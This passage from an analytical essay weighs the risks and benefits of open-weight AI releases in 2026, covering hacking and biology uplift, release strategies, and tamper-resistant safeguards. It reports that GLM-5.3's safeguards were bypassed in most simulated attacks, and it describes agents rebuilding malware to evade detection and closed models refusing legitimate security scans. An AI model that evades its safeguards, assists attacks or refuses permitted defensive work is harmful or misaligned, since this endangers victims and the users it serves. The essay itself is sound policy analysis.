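| Attacks without the open model | 0.5 | 18 |
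| Attacks with the open model | 2.5 | 90 |
| Extra attacks | 2 | 72 |
| Attacks prevented elsewhere | 20 | 20 |
| Net effect of release | 18 fewer attacks | 52 more attacks |

The same release is beneficial after nine months and harmful after four, even with the same model and attackers. A supporter of open release could reply that the open model would also help people fix flaws faster. If it doubled the rate of repair to 200 flaws a month, all 600 would be fixed in three months, and attackers with the open model would carry out 45 attacks instead of 90. That is still 27 more than the 18 they would carry out without it, so the release would do slightly more harm than good. At 300 a month, it would do more good than harm.

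The result therefore depends on both the lag and how fast people fix flaws. Nobody has good estimates of the real rates. The example also leaves out flaws in new software and assumes that no other open model has the same ability. If one does, attackers can already use it, and a second release adds little.

### Biology

OpenAI ran the best public test of what an attacker could do with an open model's weights before releasing its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025. Its researchers assumed that someone with plenty of money and expertise would try to make the larger model dangerous, and they tried to do so first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

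Even after this training, GPT-OSS did worse in both subjects than o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The altered GPT-OSS was at most slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models others had already released. OpenAI used this result in deciding to publish the weights.

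The design was good because it tested the model as an attacker might alter it and compared it with models people could already download. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the reassuring result applied only to that summer's models. Since July 2025, OpenAI has treated its leading closed models, including GPT-5.2, as "High" in biology as a precaution. CAISI put GLM-5.2 at about GPT-5.2's level overall. This makes the 2025 result a poor guide to the open models of 2026, though it does not prove that GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 in biology.

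CAISI's own biology test of GLM-5.2 covered only safeguards. CAISI asked the model sensitive questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show that they would help anyone.

Experiments with people come closer to measuring marginal risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard tasks. Some could use language models, while the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core series, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit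 is still possible. The trial shows how much practical skill a working experiment requires beyond a good answer. Like the test of GPT-OSS, it used models from mid-2025.

The evidence for serious harm is much weaker in biology than in hacking. Critics of open release reply that biological misuse could do far more damage, and that proof might come only after an epidemic has begun. Their argument supports testing models before publishing their weights, as Amodei proposes, but it gives no way to determine which models are too dangerous.

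### Removing safeguards

Of the five premises, the claim that users can remove safeguards has the strongest support. Research on open models has shown that their refusals are shallow and that people can remove them cheaply. Monitoring, filters and account bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. CAISI tested only what GLM-5.2 would do when asked, so it treats its findings on the model's safeguards as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

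GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, and it was better than other open models at resisting outsiders' attempts to hijack it. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop an attack step by step, without an obviously criminal purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from doing such work either.

Z.ai did more to protect GLM-5.3 than most open developers do. Baptista and Chen report that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. These safeguards have to allow legitimate security work, which often looks the same as an attack, so it is hard to decide what to block even for a closed model. When people run their own copies, the screening and monitoring are gone, and they can undo the training. Axios reports that Z.ai concedes it cannot control the weights after release.

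Some supporters of open release reply that few people can run the largest models, and that companies hosting them can watch for misuse. The hardware requirement may stop a teenager with a laptop, but it will not stop organised criminals, who can choose a careless host or rent chips directly. The cost is also low. AISI estimated that one long run against its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's models.

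A better reply is that developers may learn to build protections that survive further training. This premise would then no longer hold for every open model, but none of the leading open models tested in 2026 showed such protection.

### What nobody can take back

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, which matters most when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Waiting deprives people of any benefits they would have had in the meantime, but the developer can still publish later. This is why Seger and colleagues wanted developers to hold back the most capable models "at least initially" rather than permanently.

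A published model can also become more dangerous after release. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2's weights in June therefore had a starting point for a model much better at hacking, although few people have the skill, data and chips to build one. An assessment of a model at release may understate what others can turn it into.

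Closed weights can also become public irrevocably, as antirez points out. A model is only a few terabytes of data, so one employee with access and bad intentions could leak it. The LLaMA leak of 2023 showed how quickly this can happen, although Meta had sent those weights to many outside researchers. The possibility of a leak is a good reason to guard weights closely, but it does not make withholding them as risky as publishing them, because withheld weights may never leak.

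The permanence of an open release matters more for some harms than for others. An old model that contains information about last year's software flaws becomes less useful as people install updates, and newer models replace it for most purposes. If a model could really help someone make a dangerous virus, that information would not become obsolete in the same way, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

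### Attackers and defenders

The most disputed premise is that open release helps attackers more than defenders. In hacking, both sides use a model to find flaws. A defender then has to write a fix and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. But defenders can examine their own code and systems freely, and they can start before attackers if they get the model first.

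Anthropic tried to give defenders that head start in April 2026 by restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This is good evidence that defenders can benefit greatly from a closed model before its weights, or those of a rival, become public. It would be stronger if it also showed how many of the flaws the software's owners had fixed by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

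Restricted programmes leave many defenders out. Antirez, an open-source programmer, complains that volunteers who maintain widely used software cannot use a strong model to find more of its flaws unless someone admits them to a programme. Well-funded attackers, meanwhile, can get into a programme or train an open model for the purpose. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai used the same argument to promote GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools and presenting its model as an alternative to Mythos. Z.ai profits from this argument, but there are small teams and developers who lack such tools.

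The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports the argument for open release. Closed models blocked the company's requests for help, and it had to turn to GLM-5.2, an open model. OpenAI's closed models had carried out the attack, so withholding their weights did not protect Hugging Face.

A closed model could have done the same job if Hugging Face had already had special permission to use it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at building attacks. Registration can work for a large company that plans ahead, but it is less useful to a victim that has never registered and needs help within hours. The incident shows that strict safeguards can hinder victims, but developers can reduce this problem without publishing weights, for example by approving victims quickly.

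One emergency is also weak evidence of the balance between attackers and defenders over a year. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals benefit in more ways than a count of software flaws suggests. Cybercrime involves many jobs, from breaking in to selling the stolen data, and no single job limits it. A model that works privately on all of them could let one person manage a team of hacking agents. Defenders can use agents too, but many targets, such as small hospitals and local councils, have hardly anyone to run them.

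Amodei expects the balance between attack and defence to be much worse in biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas protecting a population takes years even when all goes well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. The comparison is fair for vaccines, but other defences, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA and better air filtration, could be in place before an attack, so the delay depends partly on preparation.

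Antirez agrees that the danger in biology may become real, but thinks open models do not yet pose it. He adds that slower progress also has victims, because people die of diseases that better research might have cured. Amodei does not claim to have proved his view. He rejects the open letter's assumption that wide access favours defenders, says the opposite seems at least as likely, and wants tests to settle it. Tests will settle only part of the question, because they can measure how much a model helps each side with particular tasks, but not how fast a hospital installs updates or a government distributes vaccines.

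### Criminals use closed models too

Withholding weights prevents harm only if criminals cannot cause much the same harm with closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows that they often can. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

In one case, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude at every stage of an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic believes the operator is connected to Midnight Blizzard, a group that other investigators have tied to the Russian state. When security software detected the operator's malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. In another case, criminals who seem to belong to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software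 supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers. They also stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

These cases weaken the claim that closed release avoids most misuse, since Anthropic had strong reasons to prevent such attacks and still did not stop them before they did damage. But it could see what the attackers were doing, cut off their access and warn the authorities. If the operator had used GLM-5.2 on private servers, no developer would have had a record of the attack.

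Apart from one case of distillation, none of the attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits its stricter safeguards on those models. That may be right, but some of the models were available to few people or for only part of the period, and the company can report only the misuse it noticed. It also chose the most striking cases, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is.

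This evidence doesn't support a fair comparison with open models. Closed developers find misuse in their own records and publish some of it, while misuse of a downloaded model usually leaves no trace that identifies the model. The small number of documented attacks with open weights is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Some people whom Anthropic cut off may have continued with an open model, in which case Anthropic's safeguards only delayed the harm.

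Keeping a model closed, even if done perfectly, protects the public only from misuse of that model. An American company that withholds a model weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3 prevents little harm, because attackers can download GLM-5.3. Withholding a model matters much more when no equally capable model can be downloaded yet. In 2026 the developer in that position was usually Chinese, so American companies could not protect the public just by keeping their own models closed. Amodei accepts this, saying that safety testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible, since they threaten China as much as anyone else.

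## Release options between open and closed

Developers have several options between publishing a model's weights at launch and keeping them private forever. They can widen access in stages, limit a model to chosen partners, give researchers deeper access than customers, or publish the weights later. They can also try to build models that stay fairly safe after outsiders modify them. If this worked, it would undermine the best-supported premise in the case against open release, which is that people can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights.

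### Staged and delayed release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, with each stage a larger version of the model. Staged releases now usually begin with a product or API that has filters and monitoring, and the weights come last, if at all. Many experts favour starting closed and opening up as evidence of safety accumulates, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

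The API stage lets outsiders study a model's behaviour while the developer can still fix problems, but it rules out most research on the model's internals. API customers also cannot switch off the monitoring or train away refusals on their own machines, so a few months without incident are weak evidence that criminals would do no harm with the weights. OpenAI got better evidence about the risks of releasing the weights of GPT-OSS by having its own researchers make the model as dangerous as they could.

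Some gaps between release stages may have nothing to do with safety. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and a gap like that also lets a company earn money before rival hosts can offer the model. Unless a developer states in advance which test results would make it stop the release, outsiders can hardly tell whether a delay is for safety or for sales.

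Other developers release a model's weights only once it is out of date. In August 2025, when xAI was already selling Grok 4, it published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. This is too late for researchers who want to study the best current systems. But if OpenAI did the same with its retired models, scientists could rerun old experiments that depend on them. A long delay also avoids most of the added hacking risk. The best open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind closed ones, so a year-old closed model would usually be weaker than what attackers could already download.

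Delaying the release of a model's weights does not help with knowledge that stays dangerous, such as how to make a virus. Releasing old weights could also put newer models at risk, because attacks developed on one model sometimes work on others. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a later release possible, but Anthropic has not promised one.

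### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

A developer that fears misuse can first give a model only to people it trusts. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai adopted part of the idea for GLM-5.3 in August, though the two companies had rather different aims. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

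| | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Stated purpose | give defenders a head start | test the model and strengthen its safeguards |
| Early access | organisations in Project Glasswing | selected security partners |
| Flaws found, by the developer's account | more than 10,000 | more than 2,400, before the delay began |
| Weights | private | public from 28 August |
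| Time before attackers could download a comparable model | nearly five months | two weeks |

The last row compares Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to figures cited by Blanco (2026) on the Spanish-language Donweb blog. Anthropic could not have extended the defenders' head start much on its own, because the lag AISI measured implies that someone will usually publish comparable weights within months, whatever the first developer does.

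Closed competitors caught up with Mythos Preview much sooner. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest short hacking tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 generally while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to a small group, and O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch May 2026* (2026) quotes a description of GPT-5.5 as "Mythos-like hacking, open to all." That description overstates the danger somewhat, because OpenAI could still monitor users and close their accounts. But Anthropic's restrictions did less good once a rival was selling a model with similar hacking ability.

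Project Glasswing also had drawbacks for research and for defenders outside it. AISI could test Mythos Preview, but most independent researchers could not, so they had to rely on the company and a few official testers. Less restricted products can also hinder defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also refused the team's security requests.

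It is less clear what Z.ai's two-week delay achieved. Z.ai's partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security company Qi An Xin. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), the tests found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai announced this total on the day the delay began, so the flaws must have been found before it. Their severity is also unclear, because ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 of them as medium-to-high risk, while Axios describes that group as critical and high.

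The delay could still have helped if Z.ai had used it to build strong safeguards. Z.ai's model card gives no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation. In tests after the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for a competitor, so an independent replication would be more convincing. The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne.

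Two weeks was probably too short in any case. For GLM-5.2, the US government's CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after release, and for GLM-5.3 it published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out. Two weeks is also very little time for software companies to write fixes and get customers to install them.

Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users of a "trusted access" programme, a limit it can enforce only on its own servers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists prices for using GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API before the weights came out, so Z.ai was withholding the weights more than access to the model.

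The release of GLM-5.3 helped research a lot because CAISI, Irregular and Anthropic could examine the model without Z.ai's permission. If Z.ai had kept it private, outsiders would have found it harder to show how weak its safeguards were. The model card later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 quantized versions, which take less memory to run.

By 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers this a point against banning open models. The point is weak because misuse of a downloaded model is hard to trace. Attackers were already using other open tools. In the week Z.ai announced the delay, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

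Anthropic's delay probably did more good than Z.ai's, though Z.ai gave defenders a public warning and set a precedent for Chinese developers. A future delay by Z.ai or another company could do more good if the company published its test results and waited long enough for outsiders to check them.

### Research access and legal protection

Developers of closed models can let researchers see more than ordinary customers do. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send requests and read answers will miss many problems. A company could give auditors the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, let them fine-tune the model, or provide a version without the usual filters. It could also let them study the model's internal activity on the company's computers.

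Giving researchers access to a model on the company's computers would preserve much of the research that now depends on open weights, including studies of why models refuse requests. It would also keep copies from spreading, as LLaMA's did after Meta sent the files to researchers in 2023. But the company would control who gets access. It could choose friendly researchers, limit what they publish or end their access, and other groups could check the results only if the company admitted them too. This kind of access is therefore better suited to safety audits than to ordinary science.

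Most companies' terms forbid researchers from testing a commercial model's safeguards without an invitation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules on reporting what they found, and the technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

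A company's promise to protect researchers has to depend on conduct, because a criminal could pretend to be a researcher. It would cover someone who reports a flaw privately and harms nobody, but not someone who sells the flaw. Even a well-designed promise binds only the company that makes it. It doesn't give anyone access to the weights or stop a government from prosecuting someone under computer-crime law.

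The proposal's protection for researchers' accounts may matter more than its protection against lawsuits. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI models, because it thought the main obstacle was the companies' control of their platforms. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, companies whose models pose systemic risk promise to give suitable outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. The Code covers only companies that signed it, and they decide which evaluators are suitable.

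### Making released weights safer

Once the weights are public, none of these options helps unless the safeguards are in the weights and hard to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested one such safeguard. They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data to try to prevent the model from learning dangerous knowledge. Refusal training, by contrast, teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge that it still has.

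The filter used a quick search to flag documents that contained specialist biological terms, then a small language model to judge which of them to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, using different versions of the filter, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered data.

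The filtered models had far less knowledge of the dangerous subjects than the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated tests. The team then tried to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 more training steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models from which developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training.

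This is a good result because the comparison isolates the effect of the data. The attack was fairly small, however. Measured in tokens, it came to

(3 × 10⁸) ÷ (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 0.05%

of the original training, and an attacker with more money could go much further. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. A filtered model is less useful as a teacher, but it may still help someone who already has the right documents.

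Nobody knows how well filtering hazardous biology out of training data would work for a model with trillions of parameters. Such a model might infer the missing facts from related biology or learn a lot from a few documents that the filter missed. Filtering can also make the model less useful to legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers who need the same knowledge. OpenAI nevertheless filtered some of this material from the training data of GPT-OSS, so the method is practical for a large company.

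Filtering is much less promising for hacking. A good programmer already has most of the skills needed to find a software flaw, and developers don't want a model that can't program. Z.ai reports in GLM-5.3's model card that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it increased post-training. Z.ai had deliberately included security tasks in that training. It could have left them out, but the model would probably still have gained some hacking ability by getting better at general programming.

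**Modular training.** Another approach is to let the model learn dangerous material but store it in a part that the developer can delete. In his July statement, Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on such methods as a promising way to make open weights safer. Igor Shilov and colleagues describe an early version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They divide the weights into a part to keep and a removable part. When the model reads text flagged as dangerous, the training program changes only the second part:

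change to kept weights = 0,

change to removable weights = the usual training update.

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. In tests on small models, this method handled mislabelled documents better than filtering did. One of the models was trained on Wikipedia and then had its knowledge of biology removed. Restoring the removed knowledge took seven times as many training steps as with an older method that removes knowledge after training.

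Modular training could also work well with vetted access. A developer could train one model, give only approved biologists the complete version, and publish a version with some modules removed. However, the experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and a sevenfold increase in the resources needed for an attack is of limited value if the original attack needed few.

**Tamper resistance.** A developer can also prepare a model for later attacks. During training, a program repeatedly imitates someone trying to restore a dangerous ability and then adjusts the weights to make that harder. It tries to minimise

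errors on ordinary tasks + λ × dangerous ability after a simulated attack,

where λ sets how much the developer cares about resistance compared with usefulness. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that safeguards made this way survived hundreds of steps of hostile training. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined this and a similar method and found that modest changes to the test could make the protection fail. A defence trained against known attacks may simply not have met the right one.

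No safeguard known today withstands every kind of modification, as a recent preprint mentioned by Newsroom America concluded. Safeguards that make attacks harder are still worth having because they could stop people who lack skill or patience, but they would not justify publishing a model whose misuse could cause a catastrophe.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, testing, deployment and the monitoring of models after release. For example, developers need better ways to test what a model could do after someone has altered it, and researchers need ways to follow how altered copies spread. Casper and colleagues describe research on safety tools for open weights as limited, and ask developers to publish their methods and test results along with the weights. Z.ai,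 which has said nothing about its two weeks of testing, would have to publish its methods and results to meet this request.

### What governments have done or considered

The table lists the main proposals of 2026 and who supports them.

| Proposal | Supporters | Stated reason | Main objection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests for all highly capable models | Amodei and parts of the industry | find dangerous abilities before release | could delay useful models, and needs other countries to take part | EU law requires tests for models with systemic risk; still a proposal for US law in July |
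| US ban on Chinese open-weight models | some US officials, according to reports | national security | attackers would ignore it | considered in July; no ban by late September |
| Limits on distillation | Anthropic and some US officials | stop rivals from copying American models | hard to prove, and could catch ordinary research | US government considered sanctions in July |
| Chinese export controls on AI | China's commerce ministry | prevent misuse, among other aims | could slow or block future open releases | draft since 16 October |

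**Testing.** Amodei's proposal would exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and most start-ups. He wrote in July that the Trump administration had moved in this direction. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues instead that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It also warns that the law already tends to disadvantage open developers because they can't control copies of their models.

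Both sides want to base release decisions on evidence, but they disagree about what to do until there is some. Amodei's proposal would hold back a capable model until it has been tested, while the other would allow its release unless someone can show that it is dangerous. The second rule is better for most models, since needless delay also does harm. For the few most capable ones, several weeks of testing seems worth the delay because nobody can reverse the release. The tests would have to include attempts to retrain the model, as OpenAI's test of GPT-OSS did, or they would reveal little about what people could do with the weights.

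An American law could require tests of American models and stop American companies from hosting untested ones, but it could not stop Z.ai from publishing weights in China. This is why Amodei wants global rules. Hedlin thinks the United States and China would agree more easily if both had leading open-weight models, because each would then be giving up something similar.

Reports of a possible ban on Chinese models came after the release of Kimi K3, which did nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. Commercial interests are plainly involved. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, although Amodei opposes a ban.

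Hedlin objects that if the United States gave up on open-weight models, people in other countries would keep downloading Chinese ones, and American safety research would have less influence on what they used. He suggests that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. He also wants American laboratories to share methods for making open weights safer with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The money could produce more capable models, but a strict safety standard would be harder to meet because nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that last.

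Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments in Brussels, Washington and Beijing all promote open models but have left the risks of the most advanced ones largely unaddressed.

**Distillation.** A company that distils a rival's model sends it large numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers. Amodei says this takes much less compute than training from scratch, and so helps Chinese developers get within a few months of American ones despite having fewer chips. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

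It is hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* examines the earlier GLM-5.1, which critics say Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on a private test of finding and exploiting real flaws, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. If the accusation is true, Z.ai must have added something of its own. Interconnects has a simpler explanation for GLM-5.3, that Z.ai is very good at post-training. Both explanations could be true, since a company can use another model's answers in post-training. A crackdown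 on distillation would therefore probably slow Chinese developers, but nobody can estimate well by how much.

A broad rule would also hurt legitimate work. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project trained on R1's answers, and many developers train small models on the outputs of larger ones with permission. A narrower rule against fake accounts and breaches of contract would avoid most of this harm. Hedlin proposes that closed laboratories also sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers, which would give those developers a lawful alternative and the laboratories some income.

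Chip controls affect open models indirectly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to such computing power. That would lengthen the capability lag and give defenders more time, but it would also leave people who rely on Chinese open models with older ones.

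China's government has more power than the American government over the release of Chinese models. Webster reasoned in August that officials in Beijing must not have considered publishing GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, or they would have stopped it. He doubted that they feared dissidents running models privately, because the state watches domestic networks closely. He thought a hacking threat to Chinese interests was more likely to change their minds.

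Two months later, on 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, so the rules would not affect existing copies of GLM-5.3. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export.

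The effect on open weights depends on details that the ministry has yet to settle. A simplified licence could be a formality, or it could let officials examine each leading model before its release and refuse the ones they consider dangerous. Such an examination would be the kind of check Amodei wants, but the government might also refuse models for commercial or political reasons. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared.
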